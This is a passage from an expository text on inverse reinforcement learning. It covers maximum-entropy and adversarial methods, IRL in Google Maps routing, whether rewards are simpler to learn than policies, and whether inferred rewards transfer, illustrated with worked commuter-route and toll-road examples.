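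Abbeel and Ng prove that closely matching a demonstrator's features is nearly as good as matching them exactly. But the guarantee covers only the listed features. If a commuter sometimes takes route B because it passes a bakery, and the bakery isn't a listed feature, a program can match her travel time and never pass the bakery. The possible loss grows with the amount of reward that the features leave out.

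The algorithm builds a list of policies, starting with a random one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest margin. It uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to the list. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny margin. Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy on the list is then almost as good as the demonstrator. The designer can pick a policy by looking at how each one behaves, or have the program choose among them at random, in proportions that make the average totals match the demonstrator's.

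Abbeel and Ng tested this in a simple motorway simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. Each learned policy resembled the style it copied. The nasty driver spent 11.7% of the time in collisions, and the policy that copied this style spent 13.3%. The inferred reward gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. These signs fit the two styles, but the theoretical guarantee covers only how well the policy performs, not the weights. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still uses the method to argue against insisting on recovering the true reward.

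### The maximum-entropy model

Matching totals leaves a lot open, because many policies can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among the policies. Of all the ways to spread probability over the possible paths that match the demonstrator's average totals, they take the one with the highest entropy, which means the most even spread. It expresses no preference between paths beyond what the totals require. When the result of each action is certain, this leads to the formula

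P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Researchers call an agent that chooses this way "Boltzmann-rational". It usually picks good paths but sometimes worse ones, so a few odd trips in the archive do not rule out an otherwise sensible reward.

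Suppose 73% of commuters take a 20-minute route, 27% take a 30-minute route, and they care only about time. The ratio of the two shares must equal exp(difference in reward). Since ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1, the extra ten minutes lower the reward by about one point, or 0.1 per minute.

With many features, there is no such shortcut, and a computer has to adjust the weights gradually. The direction comes from the gradient, which shows how the log-probability of the demonstrations changes with each weight:

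gradient = observed feature total − expected feature total.

The observed average is 0.73 × 20 + 0.27 × 30 = 22.7 minutes. Starting with no penalty for time, the model predicts an even split and an average of 25 minutes. That is 2.3 minutes too long, so the penalty per minute has to rise. The table shows the results of raising it each round by 0.02 times the gap between the predicted and observed averages.

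| Cost per minute | Predicted share on the 20-minute route | Predicted average trip, minutes | Gap, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.046 | 61.3% | 23.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.069 | 66.7% | 23.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.082 | 69.4% | 23.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.099, after many rounds | 73.0% | 22.7 | 0 |

The adjustments stop when the predicted and observed totals agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to this method too.

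Now suppose a new road opens with a 25-minute route. At 0.1 points per minute, the three routes have total rewards of −2, −2.5 and −3. Their exponentials are 0.135, 0.082 and 0.050, which add up to 0.267. Dividing each by that sum gives predicted shares of 50.6% for the 20-minute route, 30.7% for the new one and 18.6% for the 30-minute one. Nobody in the archive faced this choice. A clone that had learned only how often people take each of the two old roads could not predict anything about a third, although a clone that scored roads by their travel time could make the same prediction. The prediction depends on the assumption that a minute matters equally on every road.

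### From two routes to a whole city

In a real road network, nobody can list all the paths. If a trip passes 20 junctions in a row, with two ways of getting from each to the next, it has about a million possible routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination. In the notation of Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and leaving out discounting, the calculation is

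Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where s′ is the next situation and the sum covers all actions a. This is the calculation from offline RL with the largest Q replaced by a "soft" maximum. For the first two commuter routes, V is log(e⁻² + e⁻³) ≈ −1.69, and the probability of taking the faster one is exp(−2 + 1.69) ≈ 0.73, as before. For the trip with 20 junctions, the backward pass needs one value of V per junction instead of a million path rewards. A forward pass from the starting point then gives the expected use of each road, and so the expected feature totals.

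Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs had recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The map had more than 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described a route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained the model on about 1,850 trips and tested it on 7,403 others. The most likely route under the IRL model covered 78.8% of the distance that the driver drove. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route was already fairly accurate, at 72.4%.

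An alternative model, in which drivers compare only the best route after each possible turn, reached 77.3%. The two models differ when routes overlap. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them start along the same road. Ziebart and colleagues' model predicts that each route gets a third of the trips. The other model predicts half for the route with its own starting road and a quarter for each of the others, and these shares can change for the return journey. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw.

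But treating every path as a separate option causes another problem. Suppose the new road in the commuter example is only a short detour round a park on the 20-minute route, and takes no longer. The model now gives each version of that route 42.2% of drivers and the 30-minute route 15.5%. The slow route loses more than two fifths of its predicted drivers, even though the detour saves no time. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain that transport economists use choice models with the same underlying equations and have developed several corrections for overlapping routes. IRL researchers can use these corrections, but somebody has to decide which routes count as similar.

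Chance creates another difficulty. Gleave and Toyer show that simply multiplying exp(total reward) by the probability of the outcomes makes the model predict too much risk-taking. Suppose a commuter can take a road for 30 minutes, or try for a ferry, which takes 10 minutes if she catches it and 120 if she misses it, with equal probability. With a reward of −0.1 per minute, catching the ferry gets a weight of ½ × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.184, the road gets e⁻³ ≈ 0.050, and missing the ferry gets almost nothing. The model therefore predicts that 79% of commuters will catch the ferry and practically none will miss it, as if they could choose whether they catch it. Maximum causal entropy corrects this by averaging over the outcomes before comparing the actions. The ferry takes 65 minutes on average, for a reward of −6.5, so the corrected model predicts that only about 3% of commuters will try it.

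### Adversarial methods

These methods require someone to choose the features. A neural network can replace the weighted sum, and Gleave and Toyer note that the method still works well in practice, although the original maximum-entropy argument no longer justifies it.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that if the reward can be any function, inferring it with the maximum-entropy method and then optimising it in the same environment produces a policy that visits each situation, and takes each action there, exactly as often as the demonstrator did. With perfect data and an unrestricted reward, IRL followed by reinforcement learning is therefore an indirect form of imitation. At the yellow light, the resulting policy would drive on three times in ten, just like the clone. IRL can give a different result only if the reward is restricted or the environment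 changes.

Ho and Ermon concluded that a learner whose only aim is to imitate can match the demonstrator's visits directly. Their method, GAIL, works like this:

1. Let the current policy act, and record what it does.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given situation and action came from the demonstrator and not from the policy.
3. Use reinforcement learning to improve the policy, with a higher reward where D is higher.
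4. Repeat with the new policy.

One suitable reward is −log(1 − D), which is 1.61 when D is 0.8 and 0.22 when D is 0.2. Because the policy is trained by trial and error, its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes, and it receives little reward in situations that the demonstrator never visited.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behaviour cloning on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning. On the hardest task, moving a simulated human body, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple robot-arm task. GAIL also needed roughly as much trial and error as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward.

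GAIL does not end with a useful reward. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the discriminator cannot tell their behaviour apart, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every action. A new agent trained on that reward would have no reason to prefer one action to another, which is why Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

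Their own method, adversarial IRL, has a similar training loop, but gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

At convergence D is still 0.5, but this now requires exp f(s, a) = π(a | s), so f still shows how likely the policy is to take each action. Suppose a left turn at a junction leads to the 20-minute route and a right turn to the 30-minute one, and the policy turns left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27. Then f is ln 0.73 ≈ −0.31 for turning left and ln 0.27 ≈ −1.31 for turning right.

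So far, f only restates how often people turn left. To get at the reasons, Fu and colleagues split it into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward for being in a situation, h is the value of what can follow from there, and γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1, the example is consistent with g = 0 at the junction and h = −1.69 there, −2 on the left-hand road and −3 on the right-hand one. The left turn then gets −2 + 1.69 = −0.31. The turn is attractive only because of where it leads. After training, the engineer discards h and keeps g, so that the reward does not continue to favour left turns if roadworks make the left-hand road slower.

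Fu and colleagues prove that g differs from the true reward only by a constant if the result of each action is certain, the true reward depends only on the situation, and the situations are suitably connected. Many tasks do not meet these conditions.

Good behaviour after training is weak evidence that a method has found a good reward. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot must hop forwards, and the run ends when it falls over. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a fixed positive reward for every step before the fall is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour. A reward such as −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it rewards staying upright whatever the discriminator has learned.

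### The cost of the inner loop

Adversarial methods alternate between a small update to the policy and a small update to the discriminator, rather than solving a complete reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. Each iteration therefore takes less computation, but the policy still learns by trial and error.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) find it odd to reduce imitation, a fairly easy problem, to repeatedly solving a harder one, reinforcement learning. They prove that in the worst case, the number of trial steps standard IRL needs grows exponentially with the horizon. Similarly, a combination lock with six positions and ten digits has a million possible sequences, and a learner that gets no sign of progress may have to try most of them.

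The demonstrations, however, already show which situations good behaviour passes through, so Swamy and colleagues start many practice runs from those situations, including some near the end, where only a few steps remain to be learned. The amount of practice needed then grows only polynomially with the horizon. Despite the paper's title, the learner still improves its policy by practising and needs a simulator that can start from a recorded situation. Starting only from good situations can also bring back the quadratic growth of errors, because the learner gets too little practice at dealing with its own early mistakes. Their practical algorithm therefore mixes these starts with ordinary ones from the beginning of the task.

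Other methods avoid the inner loop by learning Q, the long-term value of each action, directly from the demonstrations, then calculating a reward from differences between values. But Q depends on how the environment responds as well as on the reward. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such methods would find a consistent reward in demonstrations from environments that respond differently.

### Google Maps

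When the road map is known, the inner loop needs no trial and error, because a graph search can find the best route under any reward. Doing this for the whole world still takes a great deal of computation. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) did it on a network with 200 million situations, training on 110 million recorded trips. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters, and training took 1.4 years of graphics-chip time, spread over many machines.

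Inferring a reward suits route planning because every trip can have a different destination. A table of what to do on each road for each destination would need about 200 million × 200 million entries, whereas the reward for using a road can stay the same wherever the driver is going. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains that Google computes the reward of every road segment in advance and stores it. When someone asks for directions, a fast search finds the route with the highest total reward. The system plans both during training and for every request.

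The researchers counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. For driving worldwide, the share of matches rose from about 43% to about 50%, a relative gain that they report as 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24.1%. The baseline was already a carefully tuned system that combined travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Results from nine test cities show where the improvement for driving came from:

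| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| IRL with a weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| IRL with a neural network | 46.3% |
| IRL with a separate number for every road segment | 49.3% |
| IRL with the network and the separate numbers | 50.3% |

The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less. With the largest reward model, maximum-entropy IRL reached 50.1%.

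Much of the gain came from giving every road segment its own reward, which suggests that the system learned facts about particular roads from the archive, as well as general preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was never closed, and drivers used the road. IRL improved the directions by giving that segment a large positive reward. This reward corrects an error in the map and does not mean that drivers especially like the road.

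Barnes and colleagues made several approximations to keep the calculation manageable:

- Their algorithm uses the maximum-entropy model for only the first ten steps after leaving the recorded route, then assumes that the driver takes the best path. This trained 70% faster than the full model and was slightly more accurate.
- They merged road segments where the driver has no choice of exit. Together with another way of compressing the map, this made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on the routes.
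- They trained a separate reward model for each region. The models learned local preferences and did worse elsewhere.
- They used travel times estimated from past traffic, not live conditions.

They also acknowledge that the reward will include some things drivers do not really want, because the recorded routes were imperfect. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so many drivers were presumably following its earlier suggestions.

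Later work has made the reward depend more on context. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) cites a study by Zhao and Liang that used adversarial IRL to learn such a reward for route choice. The paper also points out that most of these methods do not try to describe how a particular driver perceives the cost of each road.

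Tran and colleagues find good evidence that these methods can plan across large networks and learn from incomplete recordings, but little evidence of how well they work when a real network changes or when a model is moved to a different network. A reward that reproduces today's trips may not predict how drivers would respond to a toll or a closed bridge. Their responses would also change traffic for everyone else, so a forecast needs a model of congestion as well as a reward.

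## Is a reward simpler to learn than the behaviour it explains?

Ng and Russell called the reward function the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. These are three separate claims, and succinctness is worth testing on its own because simple things usually take fewer examples to learn.

Perfect play in Go can be described almost as briefly as the rules for deciding who has won. Those rules fit on a page, and adding "make whichever move leads to the best result" completes the description. The reward can seem much simpler than the behaviour because advice on how to play fills many books, but the difficulty lies in the computation needed to follow that one instruction. For a learner with a fixed dataset, it matters more whether finding a good reward takes fewer examples than finding a good policy.

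### Why the detour looks pointless

The data processing inequality gives a general reason to doubt that learning a reward first can help. This theorem of information theory implies that no calculation on a set of data can add information about where the data came from. If 10,000 human comparisons leave it unclear whether people prefer short summaries, a reward model fitted to those comparisons can't resolve the question. A policy trained on the reward model can't either, even if it writes a million new summaries for the model to score, because the scores contain no new human judgements. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons avoids a step in which information could be lost.

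Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turn this worry into a theorem. They use a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that someone prefers A to B depends on the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose A and B are the only possible summaries of an article, and 80% of people prefer A. The reward model fits best when r(A) − r(B) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Reinforcement learning with the usual bonus for randomness then produces a policy that is four times as likely to write A as B, so it writes A 80% of the time.

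An engineer could instead skip the reward model and use the log-probability of each summary under the policy as its reward. The formula then becomes

P(A preferred to B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)),

which fits the data best when the policy writes A 80% of the time. The detour has changed nothing.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two procedures agree for any amount of data if both find the best possible fit and rewards and policies are equally expressive. "Equally expressive" means that every reward the learner can represent matches the log-probabilities of a policy it can represent, and vice versa. They also prove a related result for methods that learn from demonstrations by training a language model to prefer a person's text to its own. In a simple version of one such method, the model's own text contributes zero on average, which leaves ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

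### Why it can help anyway

In practice, policies trained with a reward model often do better. Swamy and colleagues looked for the reason by training language models to summarise posts, using an existing set of human comparisons. Their direct method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons as just described but also keeps it close to its starting point.

The two-step method trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same network. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. DPO then trained the policy on the best and worst summaries as a new comparison. GPT-4o judged the final summaries, and the two-step method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. A further round of this kind, without any new human data, also improved a policy already trained directly on the human comparisons.

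Since the theorem predicts no difference, one of its assumptions must fail. Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations:

- **The new summaries are informative in themselves.** They may be more relevant to the policy's current mistakes, but their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so this can't be a source of new information about people.
- **The direct method strays too far from its starting point.** Both methods used the same penalty for straying, and the gap remained.
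- **Extra examples make the search for a good policy easier,** as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when the puzzle already has only one solution. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second step barely improved the results.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The two-step method still improved on the direct one when all the training summaries came from a single policy.
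- **Reward models cope better with unfamiliar summaries.** They did, but they were also better at predicting held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, which still needs explaining.

The researchers acknowledge that some of these factors may contribute, but they favor the explanation that checking a summary is easier than writing one. Two networks of the same size may be able to represent equally complicated functions, but training tends to need fewer examples to find a simple one. If people's standards for a summary are fairly simple, the reward model can learn them quickly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward, while the direct method searches among all policies.

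In a maze, a learner may be able to infer the reward from a few comparisons that rank paths reaching the exit without crossing a wall above all other paths. But to learn the policy directly, it needs evidence about which way to turn at every junction.

DPO uses a kind of reward, since it scores each word by its log-probability. But a good score for a word has to account for everything that could follow it, so the score is closer to Q, the long-term value of an action, than to a reward. Someone who has learned Q can pick the best action immediately, without the planning they would need if they had learned only the reward. The word-by-word score is therefore as hard to learn as the policy.

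Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is a fairly simple task.

They then made writing as easy as judging by asking for two-word summaries, and the advantage of the two-step method shrank to at most about one percentage point. In another experiment, they made judging harder by scoring each summary with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many of its words appear in the same order in a summary written by a person. A reward model would have to encode the person's summary of every post to predict that score exactly, and a policy that encoded those summaries could copy them. The two-step method brought no improvement in this experiment, although more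 training with the direct method still raised the score slightly.

These results fit the explanation well, but two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in other ways. They may leave less room for improvement, and GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the comparisons for them. If the explanation is right, the gap should close once there are enough human comparisons to determine the policy completely. In the experiments, the gap stayed about the same from small fractions of the data up to the full set. Swamy and colleagues think that closing it would take far more data than they had, so this prediction has not yet been properly tested.

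### Questions with many right answers

Demonstrations contain another kind of complexity that a learner may not need. Suppose the task is to write a given number as the sum of two positive whole numbers. For 10, there are nine right answers if the order counts, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1. One rule can check them all, but a demonstrator has to choose one answer.

There are 1 × 2 × … × 10 = 3,628,800 ways to choose one right answer to each of the ten questions from 2 to 11, and a clone uses its demonstrations to learn which right answers the demonstrator prefers. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning requires a number of demonstrations proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. That logarithm is about 15 for these ten questions and about 364 for the hundred questions from 2 to 101, while the rule for checking the answers stays the same.

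Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that when the demonstrator is always right, assuming a simple reward is strictly weaker than assuming a simple demonstrator. If there are only a thousand possible demonstrators, an engineer can write down a thousand candidate rewards, each accepting exactly the answers that one demonstrator might give. A learner that does well under the true demonstrator's candidate reward also does well under the real reward, because that demonstrator's answers are all right. But a small set of possible rewards doesn't imply a small set of possible demonstrators, because a single reward can allow an unlimited number of perfect demonstrators who differ in how often they give each right answer.

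Knowing that the reward is simple doesn't help if the learner fits the demonstrations in the usual way. In one example game, the player names a whole number from 1 to 20. The right answers are "10 or more", but the learner knows only that they are either "10 or more" or "10 or less". The demonstrator always says 10, which is right under both rules.

An engineer might give each rule a policy that picks evenly among the answers that rule counts as right, then choose the policy that makes the recordings most likely. The true rule counts 11 answers as right and the false rule counts 10, so their policies give each recording a probability of 1/11 and 1/10 respectively. After 100 recordings, the false rule's policy makes the whole set 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 times as likely as the true rule's policy does, and this ratio grows with more recordings. The engineer therefore chooses the false rule's policy,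 which gives an answer that is actually right only one time in ten.

A more flexible clone would learn to say 10, but flexibility causes trouble with new questions. Suppose the learner is unsure whether only answer A is ever right or whether A and B are both always right, and the demonstrator always answers A. A policy that says A on every recorded question and B on every new one fits the recordings perfectly. It is also a perfect policy if both answers are right, so the likelihood does not rule it out. A real neural network would probably keep saying A, but because of its own tendency towards simple patterns rather than because of the likelihood.

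In both examples, the safe answer is one that all the remaining rules accept. When there is no such answer, Joshi and colleagues let the rules vote:

1. Give every candidate rule a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the greatest total weight of rules that accept it.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and remove every rule that rejects it.
4. Among the rules that are left, double the weight of those that reject the learner's own answer, then go on to the next question.

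The learner never finds out whether its own answer was right, so the doubling may seem odd. But the total weight cannot grow. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the weight that step 4 adds is at most the weight that step 3 removes. Meanwhile, each mistake by the learner doubles the weight of the true rule. After M mistakes the true rule has a weight of at least 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total, |R|, the number of candidate rules. Therefore

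M ≤ log₂ |R|.

With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many right answers each question has. Without the doubling, a plain majority vote could make about half a million mistakes in the worst case. If the learner can give three answers to each question and needs only one to be right, the limit falls to 9 mistakes.

The same method works with a fixed set of demonstrations. The number needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to log |R|, and a version for imperfect demonstrators needs more demonstrations. An earlier algorithm by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire could give a similar guarantee, but when the demonstrator is perfect, its bound shrinks more slowly as data is added.

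Joshi and colleagues argue that a simple reward can make good behaviour easier to learn even if the reward remains unknown. In the number game, their learner outputs 10 from the start and never identifies which rule is true. They do not claim to recover the true reward, which they argue may be impossible from demonstrations alone.

It is also unclear how to use the method with large models. A reward network with N parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^(32N) versions, and a straightforward program would have to store a weight for every one. The formula favours learning rewards only if the true reward belongs to a set smaller than the set of policies. If the policy network has as many parameters as the reward network, log |R| equals the logarithm of the number of policies and the formula gives rewards no advantage.

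### Inferring rewards from text

Researchers have tested related ideas on language models, though with methods that are easier to run. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared IRL with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on summaries, translation and school mathematics. Leaving out discounting, their main method minimises the average of

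−log π(a | s) + λ · r(s, a)², where r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

The left-hand term is the cloning loss. The reward r is the one that would lead a Boltzmann-rational writer to choose each token with the policy's probability, and V is the value of the text so far. The penalty keeps the inferred rewards small and links each token to what comes after it. When λ = 0, only the cloning loss remains.

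This method made the models' output more varied and slightly improved their performance. On the smallest part of a summarisation dataset, the cloned model got worse with more training, while the IRL model did not. The gains were generally larger when there was less data or the answers were longer, as one would expect if the reward were easier to learn than the behaviour. But the penalty may also help simply by preventing overfitting.

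Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the inferred rewards reflected the quality of new answers, using a version of the method that also learned from the model's own output. The rank correlation between reward and quality was 0.64 for summaries (measured by the words they shared with a reference summary) and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for mathematics. They suggest that correctness was harder to learn because it depends only on the final number, while the reward covers every token. Even a rule as short as "the answer must be correct" can therefore be hard to infer from worked solutions.

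*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses IRL to train models that reason before they answer. The data contain questions and expert answers but not the experts' reasoning. Cloning the answers exactly would require summing the probability of each answer over every possible line of reasoning, which is not feasible. Instead, a critic compares the expert's answer with the model's and tries to identify the expert's, with the option of calling a tie. The model earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller reward for a tie. One network learns both roles by reinforcement learning.

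The table compares this method with supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers and, where possible, with reinforcement learning from a program that checks answers exactly. In Countdown, the model must make 24 from four numbers, and DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. The poetry row shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned critic | Exact checker |
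|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | None available |

A critic predictably helps with Countdown, where checking an answer is much faster than finding one. It also helps with DeepMath, which Cai and colleagues chose as a task where checking is about as hard as solving. Their critic sees the expert's answer alongside the model's, so it can often compare the two without solving the problem. When a 1.5-billion-parameter critic had to judge each answer on its own, the model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 36.9%, close to the 35.7% from supervised fine-tuning.

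The trained critic was still useful without the expert. When the smallest model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%.

These experiments show that a reward inferred from text can be useful, but they are weaker evidence that it is simpler than the text. The models trained with a critic also learned to reason at length, while those trained on bare answers did not. On Countdown, a larger token budget made no difference to the fine-tuned model, but the critic-trained model improved from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. Part of the advantage therefore comes from practice at reasoning, as in other uses of reinforcement learning.

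### When the behaviour is simpler

The answer depends on the reward, as *Learning from Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2013) showed in an early comparison. The paper began by comparing the theoretical guarantees for cloning and for one IRL algorithm. The guarantee for IRL contained an extra error from estimating the reward, which suggested that learning a reward first could only make the imitation worse.

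Their experiments had more mixed results. They generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 situations and 5 to 10 actions, and trained cloning and two IRL methods on a single demonstration of 50 to 500 steps. When every action in every situation had its own random reward, cloning did better as the amount of data grew. IRL compared more favourably when at most one in 50 of these rewards was nonzero, and it did better than cloning when the reward depended only on the situation.

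The amount of numbers to be learned explains part of this pattern. With 75 situations and 7 actions, a separate reward for every action in every situation takes 525 numbers, while the best policy takes only 75 actions. If at most one in 50 rewards is nonzero, only about ten matter. Piot and colleagues also point to the harm done by a wrong action. When there are rewards everywhere, a wrong action does little harm because the next situation offers similar opportunities. When rewards depend only on where the agent is, a wrong action can lead it away from high-reward situations for a long time, so a clone's mistakes do more harm.

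The comparison was also somewhat unfair to cloning, because the IRL methods could use a complete description of how each problem worked when they turned the reward into a policy. This extra information may partly explain their advantage.

More recent theory puts the two approaches on an equal footing. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are a weighted sum of d features, with a bonus for randomness. If the results of actions are certain and some reward of this form explains the demonstrator, the error in reproducing the demonstrator's runs shrinks in proportion to

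d / n,

where n is the number of recorded runs. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only as 1/√n, so cutting the error to a tenth took a hundred times as much data instead of ten times. But cloning has the same d/n rate when the demonstrator's policy depends on d features in a similarly simple way.

So neither approach has a built-in statistical advantage, and the one that needs fewer features should need less data. If 20 features are enough for the reward but a policy needs 2,000, cloning would take roughly a hundred times as many runs to reach the same error. If the numbers were reversed, cloning would need less data. When the results of actions are uncertain, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method may need more data than one would expect from d.

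In driving, some behaviours are simpler to learn directly and others are simpler to learn through a reward. "Stop at a red light" is a simple policy that behavioural cloning can learn from a modest number of recordings. To derive the same rule from a reward, a learner would have to weigh delays against fines and collisions, and predict what the crossing traffic will do. A reward is simpler for choosing a route, because one reward can serve every destination, as in Google Maps, while a policy needs different turns for each.

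## Does an inferred reward carry over to new situations?

Google Maps can use one reward for every destination because the road network stays the same. Ng and Russell's claim that a reward is "transferable" suggests something stronger, that a reward inferred in one set of circumstances is still right when the circumstances change. The argument for this is short:

1. What people do depends on their goals and their circumstances.
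2. Their goals stay the same when their circumstances change.
3. So anyone who knows people's goals can work out what they would do in new circumstances, even without records.

Suppose a city closes a bridge. Recordings of ambulances crossing it do not show what the drivers will do now. But if we know they wanted to reach the hospital quickly, we can look for the next fastest route.

Step 2 is not always true. A driver who is late for an appointment cares more about each minute than usual, so a description of her goals would have to account for lateness. Even if people's goals never changed, the argument would help only someone who already knew them. A learner has to infer them from the records, which may fit several different goals.

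### Two explanations for one toll road

Suppose drivers can choose between two routes. Route A takes 20 minutes and has a $2 toll, while route B takes 30 minutes and is free. The records show that 73% of drivers choose A. If each minute costs a driver t points and each dollar costs d points, A's total is higher than B's by

10t − 2d.

Under the maximum-entropy model, a 73% share means that this difference is about 1. Many pairs of costs satisfy that condition, and they give very different forecasts of what would happen if the toll rose to $6:

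| Cost per minute | Cost per dollar | Share on A, $2 toll | Share on A, $6 toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 73% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 73% | 5% |

Recording a million more drivers would make the 73% estimate more precise, but all four rows would still fit the data. A reward is "identifiable" from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. The drivers' reward is not identifiable here because every driver faced the same choice.

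A clone has the same problem. If it takes the toll as an input but was trained only on $2 tolls, its forecast for a $6 toll depends on how its network extrapolates. The problem is easier to miss with IRL, because the program usually returns a single reward, and an engineer may not realise that others fit the data equally well.

Some forecasts are reliable even though the reward is unknown. Suppose another pair of routes lets drivers save 20 minutes for $4. The difference is 20t − 4d, exactly twice the old one, so every row of the table gives the same forecast, that 88% of drivers will pay.

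Data from a different toll would also help. If half the drivers chose A when the toll was $4, then 10t = 4d. Together with 10t − 2d = 1, this gives t = 0.2 and d = 0.5, and the forecast for a $6 toll is 27%.

### Rewards that no demonstration can tell apart

In general, a learner that assumes only that the demonstrator acts as well as possible can't even rule out a reward of zero for everything, because under that reward all policies are equally good and any behaviour is optimal. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this reward among the degenerate solutions to the inverse reinforcement learning problem.

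Maximum-entropy fitting rules out a reward of zero by using the frequency of each choice. A reward of zero predicts that drivers split evenly between the two routes, which the 73% share contradicts.

But it can't rule out another family of alternatives. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if a designer replaces the reward R with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

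Here s′ and γ mean the same as before, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation and is zero wherever a run ends. This change is called potential shaping. It works because the intermediate values of Φ cancel. With γ = 1, a run through situations 1, 2 and 3 gains Φ(2) − Φ(1) at the first step and Φ(3) − Φ(2) at the second, which add up to Φ(3) − Φ(1) regardless of the route between situations 1 and 3.

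Suppose a robot in a corridor can open a red door, which leads to a room with a charger, or a blue door, which leads to an empty room. Its owner cares only that it charges its battery, and charging is worth 10 points. Let Φ be 10 in the charger room and zero everywhere else.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open the red door | 0 | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Use the charger | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
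| Open the blue door | 0 | 0 |

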